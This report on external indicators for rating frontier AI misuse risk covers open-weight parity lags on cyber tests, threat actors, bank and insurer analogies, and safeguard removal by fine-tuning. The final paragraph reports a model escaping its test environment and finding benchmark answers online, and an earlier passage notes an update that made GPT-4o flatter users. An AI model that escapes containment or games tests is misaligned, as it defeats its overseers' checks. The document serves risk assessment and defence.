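# External indicators of frontier AI risk: open-weight parity, threat actor activity, societal defences and regulation

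## Risk ratings and the signals a developer does not control

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They rate the risk that their models will contribute to severe harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon, and use the ratings to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what protections. Most of the evidence for a rating comes from tests of the model, but some has to come from elsewhere because the amount of harm also depends on conditions outside the company. An external indicator is a measured signal about one of these conditions. Four of the conditions are relevant to the misuse of AI models: how close freely downloadable models come to the developer's own in capability, what attackers do, how well society can withstand attacks, and what the law requires.

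In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into poorly defended company networks with little human help. The developer rates the cyber risk as high without safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and as moderate with them. The model runs only on the developer's own servers. Four months later, a rival releases a model with about the same hacking ability, and anyone can download it for free.

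The first company's model has not changed, but its rating needs another look, and it is not obvious whether the rating should go up or down. One member of the risk team wants to lower it because a criminal whom the company turns away can now use the rival's model, so the company's model adds little risk. A colleague wants to raise it because more people can now carry out such attacks, and hospitals and small firms will face more of them. They disagree partly about facts and partly about whether a rating should measure all the harm of a given kind (absolute risk) or only the harm that one model adds (marginal risk).

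### How a developer rates a risk

The basic document is the risk register. It is a list in which each entry describes one risk and gives its rating, the measures against it and its owner, the person responsible for managing it. NIST, the US standards institute, adopts the federal budget office's definition of a register as "a repository of risk information" in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes registers as fairly common in other industries, including cybersecurity.

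A risk rating combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Many organisations use a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and read the rating from the square where the two meet. A company that has numbers for both can multiply them, so a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million loss becomes an expected loss of $10 million a year. A near-certain yearly loss of $10 million gives about the same figure, but few people would treat the two risks alike, which is one reason to record likelihood and severity separately as well.

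Developers usually rate a risk twice, first as if no safeguards existed and then with safeguards taken into account. The second rating is called the residual risk. In the case above, the ratings were high and moderate. The gap between them measures how much the company relies on its safeguards, and so how much the risk would increase if they failed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standards companies follow define "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, the general management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A fine for breaking an AI law is a risk only under the ISO 31000 definition. A risk register that mixes the two could show cyber risk falling because the company's legal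 exposure had fallen, even though the public was in as much danger as before. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI, and that definition is the natural one for ratings of severe harm.

Few of these harms have happened often enough for developers to estimate their likelihood reliably, so developers have relied on testing what the model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One might be the point at which an amateur can use the model to carry out an attack that used to take a team of specialists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, finds that they typically require tighter security around the model and stronger protections against misuse when a model nears such a threshold, and that most also provide for holding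 back a release until those measures are in place.

A capability threshold is only a partial guide to risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that such thresholds apply to the source of the risk and do not measure the risk itself. A model gets the same score on a hacking test whether fifty or five thousand criminal groups want to use it.

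Indicators with limits are meant to connect what a company can measure to the level of risk it is willing to accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in most detail. The company first states a risk tolerance, for instance that the yearly chance of its model enabling damage to critical infrastructure must stay below 10%. It then picks two measurable proxies. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, such as the share of expert hacking tasks that the model completes. A key control indicator tracks the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that they stop. Each indicator gets a limit, and the two limits are linked. For example, if the model completes more than half of the tasks, the safeguards must stop at least 99% of the requests. The risk tolerance and the level of danger together determine the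 minimum strength of the safeguards, and more generally, any two of the three determine the third.

A limit is useful because people agree on it beforehand. Once someone crosses it, everyone can discuss what to do without first arguing over whether the number matters.

Whether stopping 99% of requests is enough depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets can defend themselves. The pairing therefore rests on a hidden assumption that the company's estimates of both, made at a particular date, still hold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers may find new methods or build better tools around a model, and that the company may then need new safeguards even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

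A company can notice this by setting a limit on an external indicator. Its risk register might require the owner of the cyber entry to re-examine the entry within thirty days if any downloadable model comes within five points of the company's own model on the hacking test. In the opening case, the rival's release would have crossed that limit and forced a review, but it would not have determined the result.

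### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that turn an input into an output. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, whereas anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between full secrecy and full openness, but the important step for risk ratings is when copies of the weights leave the developer's control.

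The developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate filters, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and change the model quickly. It loses nearly all of this control after an open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the model itself, but further training on a modest set of harmful examples can remove them. With enough further training, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model, so safeguards of this kind can at most make the work slow and expensive.

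A developer also cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month when they wrote. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which will put off casual users, but copies on private machines keep working, and people who have an old version don't have to install a safer one.

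Removing a model's safeguards takes skill, but this requirement offers less protection than one might expect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to a model developer's. Ordinary users cannot retrain a large model, but they can download a version that a professional team has retrained and published.

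The contrast between closed and open models has limits. People trick closed models into giving harmful answers, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would have everything an open release provides. The largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise to run, which for now keeps out some people who would misuse them. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues regard this as one of the most durable defences, because an attacker cannot recover knowledge that the model never learned. It does not help if the attacker supplies the missing information later.

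The residual rating of an open-weight model should be close to its rating without safeguards, and it should reflect the most dangerous version that a capable group could make from the weights. If the outside world becomes more dangerous, the developer of a closed model can revise its rating and tighten access the same week. The developer of an open-weight model can also revise its rating, but, as Tse and colleagues accept, everyone else then has to respond. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to judge future attackers and future defences before release.

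### The chain from model to harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues break the risk of an attack into four factors: the number of threat actors (people, groups or states that may try to misuse a model), the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the same factors to cyberattacks. Multiplied together, they give the expected harm per year. One more factor, the share of would-be attackers who get past the safeguards, makes the developer's own contribution visible:

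*expected yearly harm = would-be attackers × share who get past the safeguards × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

The model's ability affects several factors in this formula, so it is not listed as a separate one. A more able model can draw in people who could not have mounted an attack before, let each attacker try more often, and raise both the chance of success and the damage. Society's defences, such as software patching, the screening of DNA orders and policing, mainly reduce the chance of success and the damage, although the prospect of arrest may also reduce the number of people who try.

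The four external indicators fit onto the chain as follows.

| Part of the chain | Who controls it | External indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the model | The developer for its own model, rivals for theirs | Parity: whether an open-weight or rival model matches the developer's in a given dangerous ability |
| Number and skill of people who would misuse it | Mostly the people themselves | Threat actor activity |
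| Strength of safeguards | The developer, as long as the model stays closed | Regulation, where the law sets a minimum |
| Strength of society's defences | Software firms, hospitals, DNA suppliers, police, governments | Societal defences |

Regulation fits the table least well. A law can require developers to keep certain safeguards. It can also require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which strengthens society's defences, or raise the penalties for hacking, which may deter some attackers. A law can also leave the chain unchanged and only expose the developer to a fine.

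A developer decides how capable its model is, how strong its safeguards are and how well it guards the weights. It has some influence over the other factors that affect risk. For example, it can report software flaws to the people who can fix them, or pass what it learns about criminals to the police. But it cannot set the number of criminals or make a hospital install an update, and it has no say over what a rival publishes.

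An invented example shows how far these outside factors can move a rating even when the model stays the same. Suppose that 500 criminal groups would use the developer's closed model for break-ins if they could, and that its safeguards stop 90% of them. The remaining 50 groups make four attempts a year each, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attempts, ten successes and $20 million of harm a year. If the number of interested groups doubles, the harm doubles to $40 million, and the safeguards would have to stop 95% of the groups to bring it back to $20 million. If the number of groups stays at 500 but companies patch their software faster, so that only one attempt in forty succeeds, the harm falls to $10 million. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude, without numbers, that the same ability can be above or below the acceptable level of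 risk, depending on how resilient society is when the model comes out.

Parity works differently because it opens a second route to the same harm. The first set of figures can be extended to include the rival's free model, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Suppose that 300 of the 450 groups the developer had turned away have the skill and computers to run it, and that 40 of the 50 groups that had got through switch to it because nobody can close their accounts there. For simplicity, this example assumes that groups without a model do no harm. The harm done with the developer's model then falls from $20 million to $4 million a year, while the total harm from such attacks rises from $20 million to $140 million. That total depends heavily on how many groups can use the free model. If only 10 of the 450 could, it would rise to just $24 million.

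## How banks and insurers use signals from outside the firm

Banks and insurers have long had to estimate risks that depend on conditions outside the firm, and their supervisors have written detailed rules for doing this. AI developers can learn from the rules that lasted and from those that supervisors dropped.

### Another bank's loss as evidence

Banks must hold capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Part of it covers operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, staff misconduct, system breakdowns and outside events such as fraud or hacking. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international banking rules. Its 2004 rules, Basel II, let a bank calculate this part of its capital with its own model if its supervisor agreed. The committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) required the model's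 estimate to be high enough that yearly losses would exceed it only about once in a thousand years.

The Committee asked for at least five years of data on the bank's own losses. Such a period will often contain no disaster, so the Committee also required three other inputs.

| Input | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal losses | Amount, date and cause of the bank's own losses | Few very large losses |
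| External losses | The same facts about losses at other firms | Other firms differ in size, business and controls |
| Scenario analysis | Experts' estimates of how likely and how costly a severe loss would be | Experts may be overconfident or have a stake in the answer |
| Business environment and internal control factors | Signs that the risk is changing, such as rapid growth or poor audit results | Managers have to judge how far each sign should move the estimate |

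Each bank chose how to weight the four inputs but had to justify its choice. Scenarios and environment factors could count for more in a business line with few recorded losses. A bank could not count the same improvement twice, for instance by lowering the estimated loss in a fraud scenario because of a new control and then lowering the final figure for the same control.

A bank had to take several steps before a loss at another bank affected its estimate. It first had to find out about the loss, either from public reports or from a pool of loss data to which many firms contribute. *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS, compares these sources. Public reports explain more about the causes but cover mostly large, newsworthy losses, while pools cover a wider range under common rules but give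 less detail. ORX, an industry association that runs such pools for banks and for insurers, has data from more than 100 firms on over €500 billion of losses.

The bank then selected the losses relevant to its own business. The agencies wanted objective criteria for this selection, so that managers could not drop a large loss because they felt it would never happen to them.

The next step was to scale the losses, since the same failure may cost a large bank more than a small one. Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa estimated a scaling coefficient of about 0.23 in *Is The Size Of An Operational Loss Related To Firm Size?* Used as an exponent, it converts a $100 million loss at one bank to about $59 million at a bank a tenth of the size (100 × 0.1^0.2324), whereas dividing by ten would give $10 million. They suspected that most of the variation in losses came from the type of business, the quality of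 management and the controls. Dahen and Dionne accordingly added location, business line and type of risk to their conversion in *Scaling Models for the Severity and Frequency of External Operational Loss Data*. Selvaggi found in *It's all relative* that insurers' pooled losses needed scaling too.

Banks typically used losses at other firms to build a separate model of how large losses can get, then combined its results with those from their own data. They had to show how much the combined estimate would change if they weighted the two sets of results differently.

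Scenarios and environment factors made it easier for managers to reach the figure they wanted. The agencies listed "motivational bias" among the dangers and asked for the estimates to be independently challenged. They also wanted limits on how far environment factors could raise or lower a figure, and a later comparison with actual losses. If a bank used scenarios to adjust its model's result, the agencies would accept a reduction "only in extremely limited circumstances". These rules show that supervisors took the danger seriously, but we can't infer from them how often managers skewed the estimates.

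The Basel Committee abolished the advanced approach in the December 2017 reforms that completed Basel III. *Bank capital for operational risk* describes the approach's models as so fragile that small changes in the data had dramatic effects on the capital figure. The Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) had proposed the abolition because the approach's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made banks hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios.

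The replacement is a single formula that multiplies a measure based on a bank's business income by a factor reflecting its own past losses, according to AB magazine. ORX says countries may leave out the past losses. The calculation no longer includes other banks' losses, scenarios or environment factors, but banks still pool their loss data and use it to manage risk.

Conlon, Huan and Ongena found in *Operational Risk Capital* that operational losses fell at banks that became subject to the old requirement. The size of the fall depended on the approach used, and they link it to better incentives for risk management. The requirement may have made banks more careful even though the numbers it produced were unreliable. An AI developer could likewise benefit from studying a rival's incident, even if it can't turn that incident into a precise probability.

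### A buffer that rises with the whole sector's risk

Basel III also introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, a requirement that depends directly on conditions outside the bank. Banks build up this extra capital when borrowing across the economy grows too fast, so that they can absorb losses and keep lending when the boom ends. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives a three-step calculation.

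The national authority first divides all credit to households and non-financial companies, including credit from lenders other than banks, by the country's yearly output (GDP).

The authority then subtracts the long-term trend from the ratio to get the credit-to-GDP gap. It finds the trend by fitting a smooth line with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which minimises the squared distances between the line and the data, plus a penalty for changes in the line's slope. The Committee set the weight on this penalty at 400,000, far above the 1,600 that economists use for ordinary business cycles, so the trend moves slowly and a long boom stands out against it. For each quarter, the authority uses only data up to that quarter.

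Finally, it converts the gap into a buffer. The buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, rises in a straight line, and peaks at 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more.) Between the two limits:

*buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8*

In the first quarter of 2006, British credit was £1,708 billion and yearly GDP was £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3%. The trend was 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 points. The formula gives 2.5% × 4.2 ÷ 8, or about 1.3%. Had the rule existed then, a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in Britain, would have needed about £2.6 billion of extra capital. Two quarters later the gap reached 10 points, and the requirement would have been £5 billion.

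The authority does not have to follow the formula. It can give more weight to house prices or other evidence, but it has to explain its decision. It announces an increase up to twelve months ahead so that banks have time to raise the money, while a reduction takes effect at once.

The important point for AI is that when the sector as a whole takes more risk, every bank with loans in the country must hold more capital, including a cautious bank that had no part in the boom. The Committee's reason is that banks can suffer from excessive credit "even if they have not directly driven its growth". A bank cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that its own loans add little to a boom that other lenders would have caused anyway.

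If only domestic banks had to hold the buffer, foreign banks could take their customers and keep the boom going. The Committee therefore requires supervisors abroad to apply at least the same buffer, up to the 2.5% maximum, to their own banks' loans in the country that set it.

### Whether the indicators gave warning before 2008

The credit gap would have given a clear warning in some countries. By the Basel Committee's figures, it averaged 10.0 points in the UK, 11.5 in the US and 53.2 in Ireland over the year before each country's crisis began. But it averaged −11.2 in Germany and −6.3 in Japan. The Committee attributed these two crises to banks' international exposures, which the gap does not capture because it measures only domestic credit. The buffer rules partly address this, because a bank's requirement is an average of the buffers in all the countries where it lends, weighted by its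 exposure to each.

These figures make the indicator look more reliable than it is, because the Committee chose the limits of 2 and 10 points in 2010, partly so that the buffer would have reached its maximum before crises like the American one. Economists get better evidence by fitting a model to earlier data and then testing it on a crisis outside that data. In a paper for Germany's central bank, Beutel (2018) found that conventional models based on credit, asset prices and external imbalances, when tested this way, would have predicted the 2007–2008 crisis for many countries. Economists had proposed the credit gap as a warning sign as early as 2002, but most countries had no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

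False alarms are a more persistent problem. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), tested several indicators on past crises. The credit gap passed 9 points at some time in the three years before 80% of the 30 crises in their data, but their rule of thumb is that the chance of a crisis is about 50% once an indicator crosses its limit. Some of the false alarms were early warnings, since the credit gap often crosses its limit five to seven years before a crisis. Also requiring a preceding boom in house prices made the signals more precise. Even so, 30 crises is a small sample, and in the smaller one they used to compare all the indicators, 12 of the 19 crises were part of the same global crisis.

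The gap has also been criticised as unreliable at the time officials must act on it. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap as officials would have calculated it each quarter with the gap as calculated years later. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. The credit figures arrived about two and a half months late, but the main problem was estimating the trend, because nobody can tell from the latest data whether a rise is a temporary boom or a lasting change. In late 2001 and again in 2003, the real-time figures would have triggered a buffer that the later figures did not support, and the extra requirement would have held back an economy recovering from recession.

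This makes the gap a less reliable measure of how far credit is above its sustainable level. It affects the gap's record as a warning sign less, because the Basel Committee's tests also calculated the trend using only data up to each date. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across countries and crises.

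A good indicator of when to raise a requirement may also be a poor indicator of when to lower it. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that the credit gap was the best indicator of when to build up the buffer. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, were a better indicator of when to release it because they react as soon as banks are in distress.

### How insurers follow a changing environment

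An insurer's risk can rise even if its policies stay the same, for example when storms become more frequent or criminals find a new method. Insurers in the EU and the US carry out an own risk and solvency assessment, in which they examine all their significant risks and check whether they have enough capital for their business plans. EU law requires this assessment regularly, and without delay after any significant change in the insurer's risks.

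Many insurers also keep an emerging-risk register for dangers too new or too poorly understood to price. An entry on a chemical that early studies link to disease, for example, would list the policies that could face claims, name a person to follow the research and court cases, and state what would prompt the insurer to change its terms. Asbestos is the standard cautionary example, because insurers had for decades sold liability cover to companies that used it before most of the claims arrived.

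Insurers estimate losses from natural disasters with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms, floods or earthquakes, estimate the damage to insured buildings, and calculate what the insurer would pay. New data on the hazard can change the result even when the insurer's policies stay the same. Suppose a model gives a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would cost an insurer $400 million, and better rainfall records raise the estimate to 2%. The expected yearly loss from that flood doubles from $4 million to $8 million. The insurer can charge more, write fewer policies in the area or buy more reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

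Cyber insurance is a closer analogy for AI misuse because the danger comes from people. Insurers combine their claims records with reports on active criminal groups and the software flaws they exploit. Some also scan their customers' internet-facing systems and warn those who run vulnerable software. When attacks increase, insurers can raise prices or require stronger protections, such as a second login step. They also have to watch for flaws in widely used software, because a single flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

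Many insurance policies run for only a year, so an insurer can act on new information at the next renewal. The developer of a closed model can do so even faster, but a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall them when new information arrives.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of the loss data that banks have pooled for decades. A developer can study misuse of its own model, but it learns about misuse of other models mostly from published reports, which are likely to favour striking cases, as public reports of bank losses do. Severe cases are also too few for anyone to estimate a scaling coefficient. Outside evidence will therefore have to enter an AI risk rating mainly through scenarios and judgements about the environment, the two inputs that bank managers could most easily skew. This makes the safeguards used in banking more important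 for AI: criteria set in advance, independent challenge, limits on adjustments and later comparison with events. A shared database with common definitions would also help, even if it contained mostly minor incidents and near misses.

No supervisor checks an indicator of AI risk each quarter and raises the requirement for all developers at once. A developer that responds to a more dangerous environment usually decides and bears the cost alone, while its competitors may do nothing. It also has weaker reasons to be careful than a bank, because the harm from an AI-assisted attack falls mostly on other people, while a bank's operational losses are by definition its own.

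Like the countercyclical buffer, the rating of the total danger should rise when risk builds up outside the firm. If attackers everywhere gain better tools, the total danger has increased, whichever company supplied them. The case for strengthening a particular safeguard is less direct, because capital protects a bank from the consequences of a boom whoever caused it, while a developer's safeguards stop only the misuse of its own model. In the earlier invented example, a rival's free model raised total harm to $140 million a year, of which only $4 million involved the developer's model. Perfect safeguards would have removed at most that $4 million, and some of the attackers they stopped would have moved to the free model. To reduce the rest of the harm, the developer would have to help the defenders.

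Authorities lower the capital buffer in a crisis so that banks can use the capital to absorb losses. Safeguards against AI misuse have no equivalent step, because they are not a reserve to draw on, and a wave of attacks is no reason to relax them.

Unlike hurricanes, attackers also respond to what developers do. Lenders adapt to some extent too, and the Basel Committee counts credit from all sources partly so that banks gain nothing by moving loans elsewhere. A developer that tracked only abuse of its own service would miss abuse that moved elsewhere, just as a narrower measure of credit would miss loans that moved. In the invented example, the developer's own records would have shown a large improvement because attackers had switched to the free model, while total harm rose sevenfold.

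## How close open-weight models are, and how that is measured

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model to match it on a given test. Suppose a closed model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test in January, and no open-weight model does as well until June. The lag at that level is five months. The open-weight model has reached parity with the January model, even if newer closed models solve 80% of the tasks by then. Nobody can measure the lag for those newer models until an open-weight model matches them, so their developers have to estimate it from the lags of older models.

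### The UK AI Security Institute's calculation

One of the most detailed calculations of the gap is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks that test particular hacking skills. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI averaged each model's success rates and looked for earlier closed models with about the same average.

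GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so its lag was just under seven months. V4-Pro's lag was more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed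 models for hacking even when it was released.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

AISI concluded that the lag had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months, from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing is clearer on the short tasks, because the lag of nearly seven months on the network is still within the earlier 6-to-10-month range.

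The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra runs don't help if the model never succeeds, but if it sometimes does, comparing models on equal numbers of attempts overstates how far behind the cheaper model is in practice.

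### Why other studies find different lags

The research group Epoch AI reported a longer lag in October 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

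Much of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate and AISI's short-task result comes from the end date used to measure the lag. Epoch AI measured to October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August and, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, planned to publish the weights two weeks later. With August as the end date, the same scores give a lag of about four or five months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports two measures of the lag in general ability, using an index designed to compare models over time. The lag at release is the number of days from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. The current lag counts from the same starting date to today, so it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The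 lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it had grown to 93 days by December 3. The lag at release would have been 52 days if Raschka had counted to October 23, when Moonshot opened the model to users of its own service. For misuse risk, the right date is when Moonshot published the weights, because until then it could still control access.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was much further behind, at 175 days when it was released and 177 on December 3. Raschka's earlier figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

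These figures show no steady trend in general ability, and other studies don't settle whether there is one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in a study from October 2025 and four months in one from May 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found, from external data, that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

Tests can also measure the gap between models in points rather than months. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about turning known software flaws into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026)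 adds that K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of the tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

How many months a 44-point gap represents depends on how quickly closed models gained those points. They had gained much of that within a few months. According to AISI, two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

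The measured gap also depends on what counts as a match. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 had done so in three of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. K3 was about three months behind GPT-5.5 if one complete run counts as a match, and further behind if the success rates must be equal.

In December AISI compared K3.1 Pro with closed models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, although neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro's weights were published in November, which puts the lag at about five months. The lag may be longer, because Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cybersecurity tests.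 If the two Mythos models would score about the same on the new networks, the lag should be counted from Mythos Preview in April, which makes it about seven months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, which matches the result from AISI's short tasks. In overall ability, it rates the model level only with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

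| Study | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Closed models at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months at release |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months at release |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months in October |
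| AISI, December 2026 | Three defended networks | K3.1 Pro (November) | Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months at release |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | K3.1 Pro (November) | Fable 5.1 (September) | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Ergo (December) | Fable 5 (June) | 175 days at release, 177 on December 3 |

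CAISI's overall figure depends on a statistical method, item response theory, that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results, so it can compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. It scales the scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. The method's weakness is that a single score per model is only adequate if the same tasks are hard for every model. If an open-weight model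 is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking, its overall score will overstate its hacking ability.

### Sources of error

Testers may get less out of an open-weight model than a determined user would, which would make the measured lag too long. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had designed for such questions. The software that gives models tools and organises their work can matter much more. According to AISI, the best such software in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a coding test by almost 40%. A capable group could also retrain an open-weight model on hacking tasks, which the testers did not try in these evaluations.

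The treatment of safeguards has a similar effect if the question is what an attacker can use. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. For some attackers, a weaker model that always helps may already be more useful than a stronger one that often refuses.

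Small samples add noise in both directions. Only eight of AISI's 70 short tasks were at the expert level. UK AISI and CAISI estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone and warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models. K3 succeeded in one of ten runs on the network, which is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The same model can also get different scores on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one later that month.

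Training on test questions can make the lag look shorter than it is. Developers may do this deliberately, or public questions may end up in the text they collect from the web. CAISI compared scores on a public programming test and its own private one. On the public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On the private test, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below Opus 4.6 on the private test. The private test may be harder or measure a different skill, so the wider gap does not prove that Z.ai trained on the public questions. Models can also cheat during a test. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online.

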